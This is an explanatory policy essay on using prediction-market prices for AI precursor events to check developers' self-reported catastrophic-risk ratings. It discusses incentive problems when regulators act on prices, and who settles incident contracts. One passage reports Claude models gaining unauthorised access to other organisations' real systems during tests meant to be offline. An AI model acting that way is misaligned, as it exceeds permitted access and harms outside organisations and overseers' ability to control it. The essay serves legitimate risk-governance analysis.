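# Prediction markets on AI precursor events as a check on developers' reported risk

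## What do AI developers report about catastrophic risk, and why would anyone want a market to check it?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems publish their own assessments of whether those systems could cause a catastrophe, such as a mass-casualty attack or a lasting loss of human control. Outsiders have few ways to test these assessments. One proposed test is a prediction market, where people trade event contracts. An event contract pays a fixed sum, here $1, if a stated event happens by a stated date, and nothing otherwise, so readers can take its price as a probability. Few people would trade on the end of civilisation, so the contracts would cover smaller, observable events that probably come before a catastrophe or make one more likely. These precursor events include serious incidents, models that cross a capability threshold, and regulatory actions. If the contract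 prices seem inconsistent with the risk a developer reports, the developer would need to explain the discrepancy.

### What developers publish

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, issues a general risk report every few months and a system card, a long technical document, with each new model. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial run for the series, rated the risk that Claude models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 covered four risks. It rated both sabotage by an AI model inside an organisation and help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from automated research and development (R&D) as "very low", and the risk from help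 with novel chemical and biological weapons as low "but with substantial uncertainty".

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, in which a system acts in ways its makers would reject, from "very low" to "low" after a run of cybersecurity incidents. The company's *System Card* (2026) for its September models likewise describes the risk of catastrophic harm as now "low rather than very low".

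None of these ratings comes with a probability. The February report contains a figure of 50%, but it describes the size of the harm. Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, relative to a baseline that the report does not state. On automated R&D, the August report acknowledges that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood".

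That August document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), nevertheless comes close to a calculation. A post on LessWrong, a forum with a long tradition of arguing about AI risk, sets out the structure. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards fail to stop. It then divides the main part of that risk by kind of misalignment: the kind it already knows about, an unknown kind that would appear across many situations ("pervasive"), and an unknown kind that would appear only in particular contexts. For each kind it multiplies three terms and adds up the results:

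risk = (probability that it occurs) × (expected harm if it occurs) × (share of that harm left unmitigated)

The factors are then rated in words, which can't be multiplied. The probability of known misalignment is "high", since Anthropic has observed it. The probability of pervasive misalignment is "very low", and the post finds no rating for the harm it would do. "Very low" could reasonably mean one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand, and the first would make the product a thousand times larger.

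Verbal risk ratings are also hard to add up. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic rates one component, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low", while maintaining that its arguments would likely still support "very low" overall. The total risk cannot be lower than the risk from one of its parts. Any reader could catch this error if the ratings were numbers, but words leave room to argue. Mowshowitz, who leans towards "medium", remarks that no strict definition separates the levels.

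Other leading developers use different terms but leave the same gap. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels". These thresholds describe what a model could do or help someone do, but they don't measure how likely anyone is to be harmed.

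### What the law asks for

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The act defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. It sets no figure for the likelihood of such an incident and does not require developers to supply one.

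Anthropic's ratings cover a different kind of catastrophe from the statutory one. In a footnote to its February report, Anthropic explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms on the order of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with the statutory definition in separate compliance documents. An incident with 60 deaths could count as a catastrophe under California law and fall far short of one in the risk report. Anyone comparing a market price with a rating therefore has to know which definition the rating uses.

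New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law. It requires developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. Neither law requires them to report a probability. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, goes furthest. Its safety chapter has signatories estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they can do so qualitatively, so "moderate" is an acceptable answer.

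The newest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general). Its six signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). The commitments concern internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) but create no legally binding rules (Kanchwala 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) summarizes part of the deal as "police yourselves". Outside auditors may be a real improvement, but they can establish that a company followed its own procedure without establishing that its final rating of "low" risk was correct. Nothing in these accounts suggests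 that the accord includes a numerical probability.

### Why the self-reports invite doubt

A developer that rates the danger of its own products has a financial interest in the result. Anthropic's initial public offering on 19 November 2026 raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). This commercial motive is a reason to want a check on the company's ratings, but it does not prove that they are wrong. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating three months before it sold the shares. It also warned investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (Associated Press, 2026). That warning may be weak evidence of candour, because securities law makes it harder for investors to sue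 over a danger that the company disclosed, and the warning gave no likelihood.

It is more troubling if a developer reports honestly but is mistaken in a way that nobody outside can see. This has happened at Anthropic, which runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters failed to cover contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The February report, which rated the risk from known kinds of weapon "very low but not negligible", came out during that period. Mowshowitz notes that in August the company reclassified the February risk as "low".

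The February sabotage rating had a similar gap. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. One of them occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model the February report focused on. Anthropic discovered it only in August, because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a batch. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. Neither the company nor its readers could consider the January incident when the February report came out, and it is unclear whether knowing about it would have changed the rating.

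Outsiders who ask developers for more information get only part of it. The office of US Representative Casar released a follow-up letter listing questions that Anthropic had not fully answered. They included which models and what period the 141,006 test runs covered, and how close a model had come to obtaining funds when it tried.

Independent reviewers do better, though on terms that the developer sets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw some non-public material when it examined the February section on automated R&D. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support its "very low" rating, partly because the analysis lacked rigour. The rating could still be right, but a competent reader with extra access could not get to it from the evidence. The review also had some effect, since METR (2026) expected Anthropic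 to revise the public version of the report.

The reviewers had less access for the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the report alone in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR expects different terms in future, but readers of such a review have to take into account that the company could have stopped its publication.

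Finally, no one grades developers' risk reports against outcomes. Anyone can grade a weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred different days by counting the days it rained, but "very low" gives no frequency to check. Even a number would be hard to grade if it referred only to catastrophe. Suppose a developer reports a risk of 0.1% a year when the true risk is 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 99% on the developer's figure and about 90% on the true one, so a decade without one would barely help show that the report was wrong by a factor of ten. A large part of the appeal of precursors is that they happen often enough to grade forecasts against.

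### One trade

Take a contract that pays $1 if an AI-enabled cyberattack causes more than $1 billion in damage by the end of 2027. A trader buys it at 12 cents. If the attack comes, the trader receives $1 and is 88 cents better off. If the date passes without one, the 12 cents are gone. For a trader who puts the probability of the attack at *p*, the expected profit in dollars is

*p* × 0.88 − (1 − *p*) × 0.12 = *p* − 0.12

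If a contract that pays $1 if the attack happens is priced at 12 cents, someone who believes the probability is 20% expects to make 8 cents by buying it. Someone who believes the probability is 5% expects to make 7 cents by selling it, which means taking 12 cents now and promising to pay $1 if the attack happens. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it until people with money to bet no longer expect to profit from moving it, which is why a price of 12 cents can be read as a probability of 12%.

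A market price is only an approximate estimate of an event's probability. Fees, the interest traders forgo while their money is tied up, and their aversion to risk all distort it, and a price set by a handful of hobbyists deserves little trust. But unlike the developers' risk reports, a market makes people lose money when they are wrong, even if no regulator notices the error. Traders also don't need an access agreement with the developer, so the developer can't block them.

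### Who has proposed it

The proposal closest to a check on developers is a short LessWrong post, *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* It argues that markets would help the public, civil society and policymakers follow what happens inside AI laboratories, because prices combine public information and also reveal what insiders know. It suggests subsidising the most important markets. As evidence that politicians respond to prices, it cites the replacement of Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate in 2024. This is weak evidence, because a disastrous debate and bad polls were pushing the party in the same direction, and the post does not try to separate the market's influence from theirs.

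It discusses the difficulties more openly. Prices might leak information that is dangerous to spread, and people in laboratories might behave worse if they expected leaks. Traders who take extinction or the seizure of their assets seriously may not price contracts normally. Liquidity may be so low that even small trades would move the price a lot. And laboratory staff, who have better information and better AI tools for trading, might get richer at everyone else's expense.

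The head of Sentinel, a group that scans news and social media for signs of large-scale catastrophe and publishes weekly probabilities, has described a larger scheme. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* (2026) imagines 100 questions about the future of AI on Polymarket, a large prediction market, each with $1 million of liquidity. The claims of pundits who dismiss AI progress and enthusiasts who oversell it could then be compared with public prices backed by traders' money.

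The essay's more original proposal is to tie funding to forecasts. A funder might promise to release $100 million once an AI-enabled cyberattack has done more than $1 billion in damage, or to release it in stages as a trusted forecast of such an attack passes 5%, 50% and 75%. With staged release, funding would start before the attack. A funder who finds the scenario far-fetched could also make the promise, since on that view it will probably cost nothing.

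The essay's author raises most of the objections. AI changes so fast that forecasts about it may be useful for much less than the few years that geopolitical forecasts are. The list of questions may omit the threat that materialises, especially since defences against the listed threats encourage attackers to choose something else. Leading questions put to a sympathetic panel with nothing at stake can turn forecasting into propaganda. Even good forecasts are useless if no decision depends on them. The author also doubts that Polymarket is the most efficient use of $100 million, and would rather give smaller sums to selected forecasting organisations.

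Neither text compares a market price with the risk that a particular developer reports, so doing this would extend both. No regulator or AI developer is known to have adopted the idea, and academic work on governing AI through markets has mostly covered other mechanisms. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) examine insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence. Their list, which they say is not exhaustive, does not include prediction markets.

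A reader's comment beneath the Sentinel essay raises the most obvious difficulty by asking why anyone would bet real money on human extinction when no winner could collect. The commenter concludes that prices on such questions leave out the most likely cause of the outcome they describe. The objection is nearly decisive against a contract on extinction, but much weaker against one on a billion-dollar cyberattack, because the people who bet on the attack would still be alive to be paid.

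## How would a market price be turned into a check on a developer's number?

A contract on a billion-dollar cyberattack can attract traders, but its price is a probability of the attack, while the developer's number, if the developer gives one, is a probability of catastrophe. Comparing the two takes some basic probability and a third number, the chance that the attack leads to the catastrophe.

### From a price to a minimum risk

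Let *C* be the catastrophe and *A* the precursor event. The developer states P(*C*), its reported risk, and P(*C* given *A*), the probability of the catastrophe supposing that the precursor happens. Since a catastrophe must come either with the precursor or without it,

P(*C*) = P(*A*) × P(*C* given *A*) + P(not *A*) × P(*C* given not *A*)

The last term covers catastrophes that arrive without the precursor. Its size is uncertain, but it cannot be negative, so leaving it out gives

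P(*C*) ≥ P(*A*) × P(*C* given *A*)

and dividing both sides by P(*C* given *A*) gives a cap on the precursor:

P(*A*) ≤ P(*C*) ÷ P(*C* given *A*)

Suppose a developer reports a 0.1% risk of catastrophe for 2027 and estimates that a billion-dollar AI-enabled cyberattack that year would have a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe. Together, these figures imply that the attack is at most 2% likely (0.1% ÷ 5%). Suppose also that the contract on the attack trades at 12 cents, as in the earlier example. If the traders are right about the 12% and the developer is right about the 5%, the risk of catastrophe is at least 0.6% (12% × 5%), six times the reported figure.

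The developer can respond by raising its number to 0.6% or more. It can instead keep the 0.1% and cut P(*C* given *A*) to below about 0.83% (0.1% divided by 12%). Or it can dispute the price by arguing that traders overestimate the probability of the attack.

Because no one can observe the conditional probability, a developer might lower it to reconcile its reported risk with the market price. But it would then be claiming publicly that fewer than one such attack in 120 would end in catastrophe, and people who know about cybersecurity can dispute that. The lower number would also constrain its later reports. If the attack happens and the developer learns nothing else important, its reported risk ought to move to whatever it gave as P(*C* given *A*). A developer that said 5% should then report 5%, while one that lowered its number to 0.8% to fit the market price would have to defend 0.8% just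 after a billion-dollar attack. The developer should therefore publish the conditional probability before trading opens, when it does not yet know which value will be convenient.

A market price can show that a developer's figures are too low to be consistent with the traders' estimate, but it can never show that they are high enough. For example, a price of 1 cent would put the minimum risk at 0.05%, below the reported 0.1%, but the true risk could still be 10% if catastrophe usually happens without the precursor. Contracts on more precursors help a little, because each precursor gives its own minimum and the highest one applies. The minimums can be added together only if the precursors cannot both happen. Otherwise, a catastrophe that follows both a cyberattack and a theft of model weights would be counted twice.

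The events also have to match. A developer's reported risk concerns its own systems, but an attacker might use anyone's. The inequality still holds as long as P(*C* given *A*) refers to a catastrophe caused by that developer's systems, but that probability will be smaller. If the developer can show that only a fifth of the catastrophes following such an attack would involve its models, its P(*C* given *A*) falls from 5% to 1%, the minimum falls to 0.12%, and the sixfold gap almost disappears. An attack in December also leaves little of the year for a catastrophe to follow, so it is better to give the catastrophe a later deadline than the precursor, and to use that later deadline in both of the developer's numbers.

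*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) illustrates the precision required. In its example, the condition is that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 for general use before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The outcome is an AI-assisted biological incident anywhere in the world that kills at least a million people by June 2029. Access to GPT-7 must have been necessary for the incident or contributed substantially to it. The condition is a product release rather than a precursor event, but a developer's P(*C* given *A*) would need to be specified in the same detail. No major developer currently states P(*C* given *A*) or P(*C*), so the check has to begin with a demand for both.

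*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* (Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh, 2026) proposes trading contracts on AI capabilities alongside contracts on employment. If traders expected rapid gains in capability but slow changes in the labour market, comparing the prices would show how weakly they think capability gains affect employment. The check on developers makes the same kind of comparison, but replaces one of the prices with the developer's statements.

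### What a gap could be used for

Publishing the gap between the market price and a developer's number is the cheapest way to use it, and would cost almost nothing. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* and *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* both propose using prices as public pressure, in the hope that visible prices will correct public debate. Neither proposes aiming that pressure at one developer's own figures. If the developer had listed shares, a published gap would give analysts an obvious question to ask. But the developer could decline to answer, and a company that has never given a number would have no gap to be embarrassed by.

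A legal duty would be harder to ignore. A regulator could require any developer whose reported risk is below the minimum to explain the difference publicly, and could order an audit if the explanation was poor. This arrangement is also hypothetical, although Abaluck's proposal comes close to it. He wants a government or outside agency to run a set of AI forecasting models with read-only access to every leading laboratory's code, training runs and research notes. The models would estimate the probability of specific disasters over periods from one month to a year if current and planned research continues. A high enough estimate would trigger a pause in development and an extensive human audit, and work would resume only once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen.

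Market prices are one input to the models in that scheme. Abaluck prefers automated forecasts for the trigger because they can change quickly with new information and can cover events on which too few people would trade. Under the proposal, their accuracy must first be tested against human forecasters. The trigger depends on the level of risk, not on whether the forecast disagrees with the developer's own report. Abaluck mostly leaves that level open, but says that a chance of extinction above 10% within the next year would demand immediate action.

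The remaining use is to make developers bet. A developer that puts the chance of the attack at no more than 2% should be willing to sell contracts that pay $1 if it happens for 2 cents each, since by its own estimate it would at least break even on average. The law could require it to offer, say, a million of them. If they all sold and the true probability were 12%, the developer would lose an average of 10 cents per contract, or $100,000 in total, and $980,000 if the attack happened. Those losses would matter little to a company worth a trillion dollars, so the law would have to require far more contracts. While the offer was open, no one would pay more than 2 cents elsewhere, so the market price would no longer show that traders disagreed with the developer. Observers would have to look instead at how fast traders bought the contracts on offer.

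Nobody appears to have proposed such a duty for AI developers. Fradkin and colleagues ask AI companies to pay other people to post offers, which would make the market more active, but the companies themselves would take no position on the event. Abaluck, citing their essay, also suggests that laboratories could run internal markets and give employees money they would have to trade with. Employees would then be betting on their own views, which may differ from those in the company's report.

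### Why acting on the price can spoil it

Publishing a gap between the market price and the developer's number barely changes how likely the precursor event is. An audit is meant to make the event less likely, and traders will account for that in the price.

Suppose a regulator disregards small gaps, because prices are noisy, and orders an audit whenever the price goes above 10 cents, five times the developer's implied cap. The attack is 12% likely without an audit and 3% likely with one, since the auditors will find weaknesses and the developer will fix them. The traders know all this. If they expect no audit, the contract is worth 12 cents to them, but that price would trigger an audit. If they expect an audit, the contract is worth 3 cents to them, but that price would not trigger one, so no price matches the likelihood of an attack after the regulator responds to that price.

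The difficulty arises only at some levels of risk. If an audit lowers risk by nine percentage points across the relevant range, a contract on a developer with an unaudited risk of 8% trades at 8 cents, and the regulator doesn't audit. A contract on a developer with an unaudited risk of 25% trades at 16 cents, and the regulator does. No price works when the unaudited risk is between 10% and 19%. These cases are just over the 10% threshold, where a market price would be most useful to a regulator.

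Some contracts would have the opposite problem. If a contract pays when the developer reports a serious incident, an audit could raise the probability of a report from 6% to 15%, because auditors uncover incidents. With the same 10-cent trigger, prices of 6 cents and 15 cents would both be correct, since only the higher price triggers an audit. The price would then depend on whether traders expect an audit, and a rumour could trigger one that later appears justified.

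Economists worked through these problems for banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, several proposed that banks issue contingent capital, bonds that turn into shares when the bank gets into trouble, with a fall in the share price triggering the conversion. Davis, Korenok and Prescott (2013), in *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers*, give a simple case. A share is worth $3.50, conversion would add $2, and conversion happens if the price drops below $5. Traders who expect conversion value the share at $5.50, which is too high to trigger it, while traders who don't expect it value the share at $3.50, which triggers it. If conversion instead takes $2 away, a share worth $5.50 can trade consistently at either $5.50, without conversion, or $3.50, with it.

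*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) shows why replacing a mechanical rule with an intelligent regulator is not enough: prices also reflect how traders expect the regulator to respond. The paper opens with the example of a board of directors that will replace a bad chief executive. Investors anticipate the replacement and bid up the shares, so a middling share price may mean either that the chief executive is adequate or that the chief executive is bad and about to be replaced. Likewise, when the attack contract trades at 3 cents, the developer may be safe, or it may be dangerous and traders expect the regulator to audit it. If the regulator skips the audit because the price is low, the dangerous developer goes unaudited and the price turns out to have been wrong.

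There is some evidence that real investors think this way. Bond and colleagues cite research by DeYoung and others, which found that the debt of weaker American banks rose in price after an unexpectedly poor examination rating. Investors apparently expected supervisors to step in, which would benefit the banks' creditors.

The problem is older than the literature on banks. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, considered a central bank that sets policy using private forecasts of inflation. They found that if the bank aims strictly at keeping those forecasts on target, there is typically no equilibrium in which people forecast rationally. Looser rules based on forecasts are prone to multiple equilibria. Intuitively, a bank that always succeeded would always see forecasts equal to its target, so it could not learn from them what to correct. They conclude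 that private forecasts may be useful but that the authorities must ultimately rely on an explicit model of the economy. This advice is harder for a regulator of AI developers to follow, because no comparable model is available to it.

Even where a consistent price exists, speculators may have less reason to trade on what they know if a government will act on the price, as Bond and Goldstein (2009) argue in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*. For example, a trader might discover that the attack is 12% likely while the contract trades at 5 cents. With no regulator watching, each contract bought at that price has an expected profit of 7 cents. But if heavy buying pushes the price to the 10-cent trigger, and the contract falls to 3 cents after the audit begins, the trader loses 2 cents on each one.

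Using the price to trigger audits also makes the market's accuracy harder to judge. If every contract that reaches 12 cents triggers an audit, and the audits lower the chance of the event from 12% to about 3%, someone who later checks the market's record will find that these events happened a quarter as often as the prices implied. They may conclude that the traders exaggerated the risk.

### A regulator with knowledge of its own

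Bond and colleagues' main remedy is for the regulator to have some information of its own about the firm. In their model, traders know the firm's true condition, while the regulator sees the price and has a private estimate that can be wrong by up to *κ* in either direction. Intervening improves the firm's condition by an amount *T*, measured at the point where the regulator would be indifferent about intervening. If *κ* is less than *T*/2, the regulator can do exactly what it would have done with full knowledge, because the price narrows the firm's possible conditions to two and the private estimate is accurate enough to pick between them.

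In the audit example, *T* is nine percentage points. A price of 3 cents is consistent with both a developer at 3% that the regulator will leave alone and a developer at 12% that it will audit. If the regulator's own estimate is never off by more than 4.5 points, it can always tell which of the two it is dealing with.

A regulator that knows the risk to within 4.5 points can still use a market, because its estimate alone would not show whether a developer was at 8% or 12%, while the estimate and the price together would. The market therefore adds to inspection and cannot replace it. When *κ* is close to *T*/2, the model also allows other outcomes in which a regulator guided by share prices steps in too often. When *κ* is large enough, there is no equilibrium, which Bond and colleagues interpret as a breakdown of trade in which dealers decline to quote a price because any price would lose them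 money. A market on AI incidents may have few traders to begin with, so such a breakdown would be hard to distinguish from lack of interest.

How much a regulator could know about an AI developer depends on access. METR's reviewers had only the published text of Anthropic's August report and would have struggled to produce a good enough estimate. If the regulator publishes its own estimate before trading begins, that removes the extra outcomes in the model, but it doesn't help a regulator that knows too little. Bond and colleagues add that a bank may be less forthcoming with a supervisor who makes its findings public. AI developers that now admit reviewers voluntarily could be expected to react the same way.

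Another remedy is to let people trade a second contract that pays $1 if the audit takes place. If the attack contract trades at 3 cents and the audit contract near $1, traders expect an audit, so the developer must be dangerous. If the audit contract trades near zero, the 3 cents can be read directly as the risk of an attack. In the model, this lets the regulator make the decisions it prefers however poor its own information is, provided that everyone can verify whether an audit occurred.

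The laboratory results are less encouraging. Davis and colleagues had participants trade a single asset with an underlying value between $2 and $8, which a conversion would raise or lower by $2. Conversion was desirable when the value was below $5. Under a fixed trigger, prices tracked the underlying value badly and there were many wrong conversions. Participants playing the regulator made mistakes over an even wider range of values. Adding a prediction market on the conversion brought prices closer to the asset's true value and narrowed the range where mistakes occurred, but largely failed to reduce the total number of errors, which theory had predicted would disappear.

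In a further experiment, Davis and Prescott (2017) gave some regulators a private signal of the kind that Bond and colleagues recommend. When conversion lowered the share's value, regulators made fewer errors than a fixed trigger, particularly if they had the signal. When conversion raised the share's value, the fixed trigger did better, even if regulators had the signal. The second case applies to audits, because an audit improves the condition that prompted it. These experiments used small artificial markets in bank shares, so they can't show how professional traders would behave with AI contracts. But they suggest that a remedy that works in theory may require more careful reasoning than people manage while trading.

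### Contracts that lapse when the regulator acts

A more direct approach is to ask traders about a world without the audit. The exchange could sell a conditional contract, which it cancels and refunds unless a stated condition is met. This one would pay $1 if the attack happens and refund everyone if the regulator orders an audit first. Traders need only consider cases with no audit, so they will value it at 12 cents however likely they think an audit is. The regulator can then order the audit in response to that price without the earlier contradiction. Abaluck's forecasts are likewise conditional on research continuing as planned, without the pause that a bad forecast would bring.

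Traders make no profit on a refunded contract. If an audit is certain at any price above 10 cents, then a price of 12 cents or 40 cents guarantees a refund. Both prices are consistent with the audit that follows, but nobody can profit by pushing 40 down to 12 or lose by leaving it there.

Worse, a trader has a reason to keep the regulator from finding out what they know. Suppose the contract trades at 6 cents and a trader knows that the attack is 12% likely. If the trader buys until the price reaches 12 cents, the audit is triggered and the trader gets a refund but no profit. If the trader stops at 9.9 cents, there is no audit, and the trader holds contracts worth 12 cents that cost about 8 cents each. So the price stops just below the trigger, and a developer who needed an audit doesn't get one.

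Computer scientists call this the problem of decision markets, in which someone opens a conditional market for each available action and then picks the action with the best forecast. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who must hire one of two software developers. The market forecasts are a 60% chance that the first would finish on time and an 80% chance for the second. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. Reporting honestly earns the expert nothing, because the manager will hire the second candidate and cancel the market on the first, which is the only forecast the expert can improve. But by pushing the second candidate's forecast below 70%, the expert can get the first hired and collect the reward for correcting that forecast, leaving the manager with the worse candidate.

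According to Chen and colleagues, Othman and Sandholm were the first to formalize the problem. They proved that when a decision-maker takes the action with the best forecast, no formula for scoring forecasts can make honesty the best policy for each trader in a market. Suitable payments can, however, induce a single expert to reveal which action the decision-maker would prefer. In the journal version of their paper, Chen and colleagues extend this result to a broad class of decision-maker preferences. A regulator could therefore pay one well-informed person to say whether to audit, but it would lose the market's advantage of pooling many people's knowledge.

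Conditional prices have another defect, which would remain even if every trader were honest. The difference between the price given an audit and the price given no audit may not equal the audit's effect. Suppose half of all developers are careful and have a 4% chance of the attack, which an audit would cut to 1%. The other half are careless and have a 20% chance, which an audit would cut to 5%. The average risk is then 12% without an audit and 3% with one, as before. Traders cannot tell which kind a given developer is, but the regulator can, and it audits only the careless ones.

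A contract conditional on an audit now applies only to careless developers who have been audited, so it trades at 5 cents. A contract conditional on no audit applies only to careful developers and trades at 4 cents. Anyone who took the difference as the effect of an audit would conclude that audits raise the risk, although each audit cuts it by three quarters. Both prices accurately reflect the risk traders should expect once they learn whether an audit has happened, but the regulator wanted to know what effect an audit would have.

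The bias shrinks if traders learn the regulator's information before the decision, because they then learn nothing new about the developer from the decision itself. Abaluck concedes that forecasts of what would happen under each possible policy would be more useful for decisions, but notes that they depend heavily on the details of the policy. Forecasts that assume research continues can show that some action is needed, but not which one. That may be enough to check a developer's number, because the inequality requires only the probability of the attack under whatever policy the developer assumed in its report. A reported risk that assumes no audit should be compared with a price conditional on no audit, provided that traders have a reason to get that price right.

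### Leaving some audits to chance

Chen and colleagues found a way to give them one. Suppose the regulator audits 95% of the developers whose price is above the trigger and lets a lottery spare the other 5%. The contract conditional on no audit then survives one time in twenty. If the market multiplies its rewards and penalties by twenty on those occasions, a trader's expected reward is

0.05 × 20 × *s* = *s*

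where *s* is what the trader would have earned in an ordinary market with no audit in prospect. Pushing the price up to 12 cents makes an audit far more likely, and the trader no longer minds. Chen and colleagues also proved that nothing weaker will do. To make honesty strictly the best policy about every action, the decision-maker must give every action some chance of being taken. With a second contract conditional on an audit, the regulator would have to audit a few developers below the trigger as well.

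A lottery also deals with the problem of cause and effect. If the contracts are conditional on the result of the draw, the developers selected for audit are, on average, no safer or more dangerous than the others, so the difference between the two conditional prices is the expected effect of the audit.

Tax authorities already inspect some people at random, and few would object to random audits of apparently safe AI developers. Randomly sparing apparently dangerous ones would be harder to defend. After an attack, an official would have to explain that the regulator had known of the danger and done nothing because of a lottery. Lowering the chance of sparing a developer also raises the cost of the market, and the sponsor's possible loss grows without limit as that chance approaches zero. Suppose the sponsor, who guarantees the payouts, could lose at most $10,000 in an ordinary market. With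 a 5% chance of no audit, the limit becomes $200,000, and with a 1% chance it becomes $1 million.

These results also assume that traders are indifferent to risk, think only about their current trade, and have no stake in the decision. A developer facing an audit does have a stake. The original design scores people's stated probabilities by formula and has no buying or selling. In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) propose a version in which people trade securities, and show that its expected payoffs are the same, although the realised payoffs may be distributed differently.

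A regulator could also use chance without refunds by making the probability of an audit rise linearly with the price, from zero at 3 cents to 100% at 12 cents. If an audit lowers risk by nine points, a developer with an unaudited risk of 12% now has a consistent price of 7.5 cents. At that price the chance of an audit is one half, which lowers the expected risk by 4.5 points, from 12% to 7.5%. A developer with an unaudited risk of 9% trades at 6 cents and faces a one-in-three chance of an audit. Different risks now produce different prices, so the regulator can work backwards from a price of 7.5 cents to an unaudited risk of 12%.

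But the regulator must not audit every developer whose unaudited risk it works out to be above 10%, because traders would anticipate this and the original contradiction would return. Bond and colleagues prove more generally that any regulator committing in advance to a rule based on the price of one security can secure an equilibrium, but only by departing from its preferred decisions over a range of cases at least as wide as the effect of the intervention. In the example, the regulator would knowingly leave half of the developers at 12% unaudited and audit a third of those at 9%.

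### A milder consequence

All of these remedies try to preserve the price while still using it to trigger an audit. It may be wiser for the price to trigger something weaker. The range of risks for which no price is consistent is as wide as the effect of the response, so an audit that cuts the risk by nine points creates a nine-point range. If a price above 10 cents triggers only a duty to explain, and one explanation in ten leads to an audit, the expected cut is 0.9 points. The contract on the 12% attack then trades at 11.1 cents, which is still above the trigger, so the developer has to explain itself as intended. No price is consistent only for developers whose risk without a response is between 10% and 10.9%.

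The regulator would then base its audit decision on the explanation and on what it could find out for itself. Bernanke and Woodford gave central banks similar advice. In a passage quoted by Woolsey (2011), they accept that a bank may, and even should, choose a policy that keeps private forecasts on target, as long as the policy is not a rule for targeting those forecasts. Likewise, a regulator whose audits were good enough would keep the market price of the attack low by acting on what it found when it examined the developer.

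## Which AI events can a contract be written on, and who decides whether they happened?

A contract on a billion-dollar AI cyberattack can't be settled until someone establishes whether AI enabled the attack and whether the damage exceeded $1 billion. Every event contract therefore names a resolution source, which is the document, measurement or body used to decide whether the event happened. A contract can check a developer's reported risk only if the developer doesn't control that source. Incidents, capability thresholds and regulatory actions differ a good deal in how independent their sources are of the developer.

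### Incidents

Governments now collect reports of serious AI incidents, but traders can't read most of them. California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The act exempts these reports from the public records law. From January 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of the incidents, anonymised and aggregated. That summary could settle a contract on the total number of incidents, perhaps a year late, but not a contract on one developer.

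The statutory definition is also narrow. A loss of control or a theft of model weights counts if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurts nobody might not count.

The European Union asks for faster reports but doesn't make them any more public. Signatories to the safety chapter of its Code of Practice send a first report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI. They must do so within two days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and within ten for a death. The code does not require the office to publish these reports. New York's 72-hour reports also go to the state. Under all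 of these rules, the developer is the first to judge whether an event meets the definition.

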